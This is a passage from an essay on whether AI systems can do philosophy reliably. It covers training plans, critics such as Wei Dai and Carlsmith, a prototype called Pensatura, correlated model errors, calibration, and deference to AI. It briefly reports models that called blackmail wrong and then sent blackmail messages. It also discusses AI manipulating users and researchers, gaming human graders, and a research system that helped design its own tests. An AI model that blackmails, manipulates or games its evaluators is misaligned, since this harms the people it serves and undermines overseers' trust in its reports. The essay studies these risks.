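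Being right about morality may depend on starting with the right intuitions, but Bentham's Bulldog hopes that training might give an AI those intuitions. For example, people neglect the scale of a disaster because they can't picture a million victims, and a superintelligent system presumably wouldn't have that problem. But this helps only with intuitions we already have some reason to call biased. Peter Singer thinks our reluctance to push a man off a footbridge is a bias, while many other philosophers think it is a moral insight.

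### Evidence from mathematics

Shulman's plan relies on skill carrying over from checkable questions to uncheckable ones. OpenAI provided an example of skill on checkable questions in October 2026. Weinberg (2026), in *Those OpenAI Math Results*, reports that the company released 722 manuscripts containing 337 results on open mathematical problems, all from a model that the public can't yet use. According to OpenAI, the average result took about three hours of computing.

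These results count against one old doubt about machine philosophy. Noichl suspected in 2024 that language models mostly reproduced and adapted existing text, and he found that they struggled to keep a long argument coherent. A system that settles questions mathematicians had left open is doing more than adapting their text, and a long proof has to be coherent. Noichl was wise to be cautious about predictions. He listed among the models' odd weaknesses that they couldn't reliably tell him which European countries begin with Q, but when he asked a newer model to check his essay for typos, it pointed out that no European country does.

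The results are much weaker evidence about philosophical judgement. A developer can reward a model for finding proofs and discard its failures. We would expect a system trained this way to get very good at mathematics whether or not it also got better at deciding which premises about free will to accept. Earlier research on transfer is not encouraging either. Yin and colleagues found only partial transfer in small models, and Cooper and colleagues found that reasoning modes hardly improved judgements of arguments. Both studies tested much weaker systems than the one behind OpenAI's results. A direct test would be to give that system and its predecessors the same expert-rated critiques and check whether its judgement had improved as much as its mathematics.

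Bad writing may also be a bigger problem in philosophy than in mathematics. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz called the manuscripts "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", although she expects to learn a lot from them. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line before they understand why it works, and OpenAI's advisory group described the release as the beginning of the process of human understanding. But a philosopher who can't follow an argument about consciousness can't tell whether its premises are plausible, so the argument is of little use to her even if it is sound.

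Weinberg thinks that some philosophical problems can be treated like mathematical ones. His examples include whether an argument is valid, what a belief implies, and which theory of one subject fits best with a given theory of another. He also thinks that most of philosophers' "solutions" are really the second halves of conditionals: they follow if certain assumptions hold. He expects AI to be good at conditional reasoning. He may well be right, in which case an incompatibilist could use a model to work out exactly what her assumptions commit her to, including consequences too numerous for a person to track, though she would still have to decide whether to keep those assumptions.

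### Wei Dai's doubts about method

Wei Dai, a former applied cryptographer who now writes about AI safety, is the most persistent critic of the idea that philosophical skill in AI will develop by itself. He thinks people don't understand philosophical method well enough to automate it with any confidence. We have axiomatic set theory for mathematics and Solomonoff induction for science. Solomonoff induction is an idealised rule for predicting data that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives simpler programs more weight. Neither is a perfect account of how to reason in its field, but Dai knows of nothing comparable for philosophy. He thinks philosophers tackle confusing questions with a method that at least some humans have but nobody can yet explain.

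AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* shows how hard it is to fill this gap. Ruthenis won $6,000 for an essay that defined philosophy as the process of deriving new ontologies, or ways of dividing reality into domains that people can study separately. Two of the judges, both philosophers, liked the ambition but thought the definition fitted only a part of philosophy. David Manley pointed out that theoretical physicists also argue about ontologies, for instance about whether strings are fundamental.

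Developers may not need a definition, since they built models that write grammatical English without first completing the theory of grammar. But nearly any reader can spot an ungrammatical sentence, and Dai doubts that people can spot bad philosophy so easily. As evidence, he cites the popularity of two-boxing in Newcomb's problem among professional philosophers. Two-boxers would reject this example, and might think Dai is the one who is mistaken. Whoever is right, the disagreement complicates the ladder plan, which would initially rely on professional philosophers as graders.

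Dai also denies that philosophical ability is just intelligence plus care. Cryptographers need both, since attackers exploit careless mistakes, but in his experience most of them aren't particularly good philosophers. The comparison is informal, and cryptographers may have had less practice at philosophy.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson sees a much smaller gap between the fields. He regards philosophy as a science, though not a natural one, and thinks it differs from other sciences no more than they differ from each other. Mathematicians don't do experiments either. If he is right, methods that automate mathematics and theoretical physics have a better chance of automating philosophy. But philosophy would also have to provide similar feedback. A system that concludes that 2 + 2 = 5 will soon run into trouble, whereas one that reaches a false conclusion about what is good could act on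 it for centuries without anything in the world contradicting it.

Shulman has a more practical answer to Dai. He expects AI to make the ways science and prediction markets correct themselves far easier to run, and to extend them to every subject, including philosophy. Systems could cross-examine each other and check their answers for consistency on a scale that no community of scholars could match. If this works, he expects strong agreement. Dai replied that he hadn't seen the ideas in enough detail to judge them, and that it would be suspicious if the same AI methods happened to suit both science and philosophy. Cross-examination would certainly expose many bad arguments, but human philosophers already cross-examine each other constantly, and the defender usually gives up a premise and keeps the conclusion.

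Dai worries most about the order in which AI gains abilities. Commenting on Joe Carlsmith's essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he asked what would happen if AI became more competent than people at most things but lagged behind in philosophy, by which point it might be too late to stop. One reply to this kind of worry is that people would notice the weakness and refuse to hand over important decisions, just as they wouldn't employ an AI mathematician that was bad at maths. Dai thinks the danger will grow as models improve. Almost nobody trusts today's models to do philosophy, but many more people might trust a model that only seemed to be good at it.

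### Capability and disposition

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Carlsmith expects that AIs will eventually be able to do human-like philosophy, by which he means the kind that humans would endorse on reflection. A system that is better than people at everything will be better at this too, almost by definition, but it may not get there soon enough to help with earlier problems. He is more concerned about disposition, meaning whether the system actually uses this kind of philosophy when it decides what to do. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

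He illustrates the problem with manipulation. Most people would agree that brainwashing someone is manipulative and giving them a relevant fact isn't, but emotional rhetoric is harder to classify. An advanced AI will face much stranger cases, because it will be able to predict people's reactions far better than any advertiser can. Asking the user won't always settle the matter. Suppose the system knows that the user will approve of a plan described one way and reject the same plan described another way. It can't ask without choosing a description, and the choice determines the answer. The philosophers who changed their minds about the disease programs when the wording changed would be in the user's position.

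To handle such cases well, the system has to extend the concept of manipulation the way people would want it extended. A capable system could write an excellent essay on how to do this and then not do it, much as some models acknowledged that blackmail was wrong before sending the blackmail message. Better scores for philosophical writing therefore wouldn't show whether a system applies the concept well when it acts.

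Carlsmith says "human-like" instead of "correct" because some questions, such as whether scientists may use pigs in medical experiments, may have no objectively correct answer. People might still care a great deal that AI extends their moral ideas in their way rather than an alien one. Training an AI in philosophy would then be more like raising a child in a culture than teaching the child physics. Dai objects that humans do philosophy in many ways and disagree so much that many of these ways must be mistaken. Developers would have to impose one tradition on everyone or reproduce the whole mixture, errors included, and he finds both options unattractive. Carlsmith accepts that different people might endorse different philosophies even on reflection. He compares the question of whose philosophy an AI should follow to the familiar question of whose values it should serve, and doesn't try to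 answer either.

Carlsmith is less worried than Dai about how much philosophy needs to be solved in advance. Nobody needs subtle philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill people or lie about its motives. People often get philosophical questions wrong, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich or whether a remark was dishonest, usually without serious consequences. Carlsmith would first build systems that reliably avoid the obviously terrible things, then use them to help with the finer points. Manipulation is one point that can't be left until later, because the systems that help with the research will already be in a position to manipulate the researchers.

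Several of his practical suggestions resemble the ladder. For example, the best human philosophers could grade reasoning that they couldn't have produced, and AI could then help with grading beyond their level. His other suggestions include training models on examples of people extending a concept while making real decisions, which academic papers rarely contain. He also wants researchers to let models reflect on their own principles under controlled conditions to see where they end up, and to develop tools that reveal how a model reached its answer. Such tools could help with disposition in a way that grading essays can't. Dai doubts that these methods will be enough, because human feedback is slow and expensive, and he doesn't think human graders are safe when a superhuman system is learning to get high marks from them.

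### Philosophy at scale

Strohmaier, a philosopher and computer scientist at Cambridge, makes a case for AI-driven philosophy that relies on what existing systems can do many times over, rather than on superintelligence. He concedes that AI-written papers are often painful to read, that models tend to dwell on minor technical points, and that there are no well-documented cases of AI solving a philosophical problem.

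Philosophical questions in different areas depend on one another. Someone working on free will may need a theory of what "can" means, an account of laws of nature and some physics, and few people know all of these well. Strohmaier expects AI agents to find the relevant claims in other debates, translate thousands of published theories into formal logic, and search for counterexamples. This takes only modest originality, which he thinks AI has already shown by finding a new way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers. More computing power would allow more attempts, so he predicts that philosophy will become a capital-intensive discipline, in which results depend partly on how much money researchers can spend.

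Strohmaier's argument works best for the fields he names as most promising, including decision theory and formal epistemology, because there a program can often confirm that a counterexample is genuine. A counterexample to a theory of free will is usually a story, such as the one about the neuroscientist who implants desires, and someone has to judge whether the person in each story is free. For the less formal fields, he makes the weaker claim that AI can map the possible positions and help establish which of them can reach a rational equilibrium.

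Noichl tried an early version of such a map in 2024. He used language models to extract 6,059 distinct positions from 1,025 papers on the philosophy of AI, along with whether each author supported or rejected them. The map sensibly separated groups of papers that discussed the same topic but took opposite sides. It could show a newcomer where the disagreements were, but not which side was right.

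In 2023, Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros argued in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI* that AI could affect philosophy as much as the invention of writing did. They discussed tools that would recommend literature, put arguments into formal logic or answer questions as Philippa Foot might have, but they expressly set aside AI that does philosophy itself. In November 2026, Clay announced that the two had built a prototype of that kind of AI, called Pensatura.

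Pensatura divides work on a philosophical question into AI tasks for investigating sources, developing arguments, examining objections and assembling an answer. It keeps this work so that later inquiries can use or challenge it. Each argument in the record lists its premises and includes a separate claim about how they support the conclusion, so objections can target that claim separately. The record also preserves rival readings of a text and distinguishes an author's original argument from improved versions of it. When an argument has a formal version, Pensatura checks its logic with Lean, a proof-checking program.

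For van Inwagen's argument, the record would list each premise separately, including the rule that we have no say over whatever follows from things we have no say over. Readers could then see exactly where a compatibilist objects. Lean could check the logic of a formal version, but not whether that version means the same as van Inwagen's English, or whether the rule is true, which many compatibilists deny. Because the record would link each interpretation to its source, Mona's mistake of crediting the argument to Frankfurt would also be easier to find.

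Keeping old work is also risky, because a mistaken premise in the record could spread to every later inquiry that relies on it, as a bad round of grading does on the ladder. The explicit structure should make such mistakes easier to trace and repair, provided that somebody looks for them. But Clay says the project already processes around 2 billion tokens a day, and he expects hundreds of billions by the end of March 2027, so no human team could read more than a tiny sample.

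For now, Pensatura handles only philosophical questions about AI research. Clay gives the example of a laboratory deciding how much authority to give a research system that helped design the tests it passed. He wants Pensatura's answers to be good enough to challenge the best philosophers on a question and quick enough to affect the decision. This account of the aims and prototype comes from the builders, and it doesn't establish how good Pensatura's philosophy is. Weinberg, who published the announcement, called the experiment interesting but doubted that philosophy is mainly about producing answers. Clay is asking philosophers to help work out what would make Pensatura's philosophy good and what would count as success.

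## Whether correct answers show greater reliability than humans

A laboratory that acted on answers from Pensatura, or from any model, would want to know how often they are right. Nobody can count the right answers to disputed questions, so the evidence has to come from tasks that people know how to grade. The table lists the main tasks and any people researchers compared the models with.

| Task | What counts as right | Human comparator | Result |
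|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing medical articles | A conclusion no broader than the article's | Expert summaries | Models exaggerated far more often |
| Supplying references | The publication exists | None | 11% to 57% unconfirmed |
| Recalling facts about past societies | A databank's entry | None | 46% in 2024, when guessing gets 25% |
| Polish school history exams | The official mark scheme | Pupils | Models far ahead |
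| Explaining China's imperial examinations | Historians' criteria | Professors and doctoral students | Historians far ahead |
| Saying what a decision theory recommends | An uncontroversial answer | None | 98% for a leading model |
| Judging critiques | One expert's ratings | Other raters on the project | Raters closer to the expert than GPT-5 |
| Giving moral advice | Readers' ratings or choices | One columnist | Level, or a slight lead for models |
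| Keeping moral advice the same after rewording | The same outcome each time | Members of the public | Older models less consistent |
| Imitating Dennett | Readers can't pick out his answer | Dennett | Experts picked it 51% of the time |
| Writing a philosophy paper | A journal accepts it | None | One success, with an expert's help |

The decision theory figure is for Claude Fable 5 on 407 questions, and Cooper and colleagues give no human score for comparison.

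Researchers compared models with people on seven of the eleven tasks, and the people ranged from Polish teenagers to history professors. Appiah and Dennett were the only famous philosophers among them, and neither comparison measured whether the answers were true. The task of judging critiques comes closest to testing models' philosophical skill against that of experts, and the experts did better on it.

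### The inference from scores to reliability

Someone who thinks that good scores show a model to be more reliable than people on disputed questions needs an argument like this:

1. The model answers more checkable questions correctly than people do.
2. The checkable questions represent the disputed ones.
3. Other models don't make the same errors, and the model's stated confidence shows where its own errors are likely.
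4. So the model is more reliable than people on disputed questions.

High accuracy on a representative set of questions would be enough to support a claim about average reliability. The condition about errors matters because someone who relies on a particular answer needs a way to notice when it is wrong.

Whether models score higher than people depends on the task and the people. Models scored higher than the Polish pupils but lower than the historians. Many of the models in the table are a year or more old, so models probably outscore people on more tasks now than the table shows.

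It is much harder to show that checkable questions are representative of disputed ones, because the disputed ones are those that nobody has been able to check. A pollster who interviews only people with telephones has a similar problem finding out what people without telephones think.

A small change to a question can also make a large difference to whether models answer it correctly. In the Wason task, a classic puzzle, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the player must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, though most people choose A and 4 or just A. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compared groups of models with human groups on this puzzle and on an unfamiliar one with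 the same logical structure. In reasoning mode, the models agreed with one another on both puzzles, but mostly on a wrong answer to the unfamiliar one. A researcher who had tested only the famous version would have expected them to do well on the other.

People are presumably less accurate on disputed questions too, so the comparison depends on whether their accuracy or the models' falls further. Earlier research on whether models' skill carries over from checkable questions gives little help with that.

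### When a model and a person disagree

Suppose two sources answer yes-or-no questions independently. One is right with probability $a$ and the other with probability $b$. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the first is

$$\frac{a(1-b)}{a(1-b) + (1-a)b}$$

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and a person 60%. The model is right and the person wrong on $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$ of questions, and the reverse happens on $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$. They disagree on 0.44 of questions, so the model is right in $0.32/0.44$, or about 73%, of their disagreements.

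If the 80% comes from checkable questions, the model's accuracy on disputed ones could be lower. The person in this table is still right 60% of the time:

| Model's accuracy on disputed questions | Chance that the model is right when they disagree |
|---|---|
| 80% | 73% |
| 70% | 61% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 50% | 40% |

After a drop of 20 points, the model would be only as reliable as the person, and after a larger drop it would be less reliable. We can't tell from a score on checkable questions which row applies.

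The sources may not be independent either, since models learn from human writing and probably pick up many human errors. If the model and the person are both right on 55% of questions, rather than the 48% expected under independence, the model alone is right on 25% and the person alone on 5%. The model is then right in 83% of their disagreements. Shared errors make the more accurate source more likely to be right when the two disagree, but they also make agreement less reassuring, because both are wrong on 15% of questions instead of 8%.

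### Why many copies add little

Someone unsure about one answer might ask the model 100 times, or ask 100 models, and see what most of them say. This works well only if their errors are independent. Suppose each of $n$ answers has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of every pair have correlation $r$. The average error then has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1 + (n-1)r\big)$$

The average of $m$ independent answers would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent answers that the $n$ answers are worth:

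$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

With 100 answers and a correlation of 0.5, $m$ is $100/50.5$, or about two. With a million answers, $m$ would still be about two, because it never exceeds $1/r$, which is two here.

Researchers have measured these correlations on questions with known answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had newer models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

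| Sources | Correlation of errors | Three are worth | A hundred would be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters | 0.1 to 0.3 | 1.9 to 2.5 | 3.3 to 9.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The tasks differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Hossain and colleagues also warn that the formula doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. The majority of their three leading models was right 93.3% of the time on one dataset, where the models averaged 92%, and 68% of the time on another, where they averaged 71%.

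Using models from different companies doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4% of the questions at least one of 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

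Answers can be wrong even when they all agree. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which all eight candidate answers agreed. On three standard sets, between 13% and 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong, and on the hardest set 79% were. Telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous verdicts. Documents containing contrary evidence overturned 14% to 26.5% of the wrong verdicts and at most 5.5% of the right ones. Published objections might have a similar effect in philosophy, but philosophers often dispute whether an objection is evidence against a view at all.

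Agreement between models can still be useful. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that such agreement identified correct reasoning better than networks trained to grade each step. But it can't catch a mistake that every model makes. On one physics problem, about how many times a particle circles inside an accelerator, every model set up the calculation the same way and got 2,500, when the correct answer was 3,536. The answer key exposed their shared assumption, but there is no answer key to expose a false premise about free will that all the models share.

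Developers may be able to choose models that fail in different ways by comparing patterns in their text. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts. They measured differences in meaning, and they used a compression program to measure how much the patterns in one model's text helped to shorten another's. Differences in meaning barely predicted whether two models would share errors on other tests, but the pairs whose text patterns differed most shared about half as many errors as the most similar pairs, after accounting for chance. A panel of models that express different opinions may therefore be no safer than one whose members agree.

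On disputed questions, researchers can measure how widely opinions vary but can't tell which are wrong. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that eight models varied less than people do in how good, safe and interesting they rated the world. In *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), by contrast, a model given only minimal background details about each simulated person, such as field and career stage, came close to the average views of physicists and philosophers of science. But a model that reproduces philosophers' opinions well doesn't provide an independent check on them.

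### Whether confidence reveals the errors

Shared errors would do less harm if models expressed doubt about the answers they get wrong. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, their confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. Like people, they were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. When guessing someone's age at death to within a year, they estimated a 34% chance of being right, but the true chance was about 10%.

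ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models with a human volunteer on 200 unpublished questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 0.103 and the volunteer scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 that someone would expect from guessing at random and saying "25%" every time.

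The best models and the volunteer have similar Brier scores, but these scores also depend on accuracy. Someone who is right with frequency $a$ and always states that figure as their confidence scores $a(1-a)$. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 that way, and varying its confidence improved its score by 0.040. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208, and varying their confidence improved their score by 0.103. The volunteer's confidence apparently distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than Gemini's did. However, this was only one person, who had internet access and a minute per question.

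The calibration of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, varied widely between tasks. When it had to spot AI-made portraits, its average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). In the question-answering tests of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), it was about 98% confident and 82% right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same questions and became mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was harder to find.

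The largest gap between predicted and actual success appeared on open mathematical problems, which resemble philosophical ones because nobody knows the answer in advance. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least an even chance of settling. After an audit, 87 remained. The model gave itself an average chance of 61.7% of settling each one, but it settled only nine, or 10.3%. It often treated a promising reduction of a problem as nearly a proof.

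Part of this gap arises because a model that picks the problems it rates most highly will tend to pick those it has overrated. The ratings were still informative. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had given at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could sensibly start with the highest-rated problems while ignoring the percentages themselves.

*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that Claude models were underconfident when naming the author of a text, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 43% confidence and was right 5% of the time. A reader who sees "90% confident" therefore needs to know which model gave the figure and how accurate it has been on similar questions, but nobody can supply that record for questions about free will.

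Researchers can at least check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. The consistency part of the Conceptual Reasoning Index does this with 567 tests that Cooper and colleagues approved. But a model could pass all of them and still be wrong about every important question.

### Whether people could certify a better philosopher

One objection to testing for superhuman philosophy is that it seems people would already need to know the right answers to certify that a model is better than any person, and then they wouldn't need the model.

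But, as the ladder plan assumes, people can often recognize better work than they can produce. Many readers who could never have invented the stopped-clock example can see its force. Models may have some of this ability too. Cooper and colleagues showed a model experts' ratings of existing critiques, then had it rate another model's new critique of a position. They describe its ratings as fairly accurate. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that simple fine-tuning can draw out models' ability to evaluate conceptual reasoning.

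Even a mediocre judge who looks only at conclusions can sometimes identify a better philosopher. Suppose a judge is right on a share $b$ of yes-or-no questions, a model is right on a share $a$, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the share of questions on which they agree is

$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

| Judge's accuracy | Agreement with a 90% accurate model | Agreement with a 70% accurate model |
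|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 54% |
| 40% | 42% | 46% |

A judge who is right 60% of the time agrees more often with the better model. With about a thousand questions, this judge could be fairly sure which model is better without knowing the answer to any particular question, so certification isn't circular in principle.

This works only if the judge is right more often than wrong. The judge in the second row rates the worse model higher, and Smith has argued that we usually have no good reason to think philosophers are right more than half the time. Shared errors also distort the scores, since an exact copy of the judge would agree with it on every question and beat both models. Kim and colleagues found this kind of distortion when they used models' answers to mark other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct, and underrated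 more accurate ones.

People therefore have a better chance of confirming that a language model is reliable at philosophy by checking its arguments than by checking its conclusions, at least until the arguments become too long or strange for anyone to follow.

### Whether to defer

Philosophers have long debated how much someone should change their mind when another thinker disagrees. Ines would face this question if a model passed every test people could devise and then gave an answer about free will that contradicted hers.

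In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) distinguishes gurus from peers. A guru is an adviser whose judgement we follow completely, as most of us follow a weather forecast. If we have evidence the guru hasn't seen, we should believe what we expect the guru would believe after seeing it. A peer is someone we consider as likely to be right as we are. Elga thinks we should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as our own, a position called the equal weight view.

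In David Christensen's best-known example, friends split a restaurant bill. One works out in her head that each person owes $43, and another, who is just as good at sums, gets $45. It would be odd for her to stay confident in $43 merely because it was her answer. Elga adds that if she favored her own answer for that reason every time they disagreed, she could conclude that she was better at sums simply by counting each disagreement as her friend's mistake.

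The view also applies to advisers who are more or less reliable than we are. If Ines had good reason to think the model more reliable about free will, she should move most of the way to its answer. But her reason can't be that the model gets free will right, because that is what they disagree about. Its record on other questions would be independent of the dispute, so it matters a lot whether those questions are representative. A hundred copies of the model with strongly correlated errors would give her little more evidence than one.

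Elga thinks the equal weight view allows some people to keep their controversial opinions. Two people who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about many connected questions, so they share few views that either could use to judge the other a peer. Ines and the model might be in this position if they also disagreed about laws of nature, ability and blame.

Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, objects that the equal weight view ignores who has assessed the evidence correctly. He thinks a reasonable person considers all the evidence, including the original arguments and what others made of them. If Ines's argument is better than the model's, she can keep more of her confidence. But she would think her argument was better even if it were worse. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that many philosophers reject the equal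 weight view, so anyone who accepts it must become less confident in it. This makes the view awkward to hold firmly, though it doesn't show that the view is false.

Sarah McGrath presents a further problem, specific to morality, in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). If there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, as moral realists believe, some people probably know more of them than others, and asking an expert whether euthanasia is wrong should be as ordinary as asking a geographer for the height of a mountain. Yet most people find it odd to settle a moral question this way. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers an explanation that realists can accept. Deferring to a peer is odd on any subject, and the people we might defer to on moral questions are usually only our peers. If that is right, deferring to a model would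 stop seeming odd once people had good reason to think it was better at answering moral questions than they are.

Other explanations would apply even to a perfect adviser. Suppose a model tells a woman that eating shrimp is wrong, and she believes it without asking why. One explanation that Hills (2013) surveys in *Moral Testimony* is that we should aim at moral understanding, which involves grasping why something is wrong. The woman may have learned a moral truth, but she can't explain it or work out whether it applies to crabs.

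*Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) accepts that understanding is valuable and that testimony alone doesn't provide it, but denies that this is a reason to disregard a reliable source. If the woman ignored the model and kept eating shrimp, she would understand no more than before and would also lack the knowledge she could have gained from it. She could instead ask for an explanation. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can produce moral understanding when it is cooperative and not merely deferential. A model can answer her questions for as long as she likes. But she may find a bad explanation convincing, as people did with model-generated arguments for wrong answers to hard puzzles.

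She can also take the warning seriously without believing it. If she gives the model a 20% chance of being right and would hardly miss shrimp, she has a good reason to stop eating them while she thinks about it.
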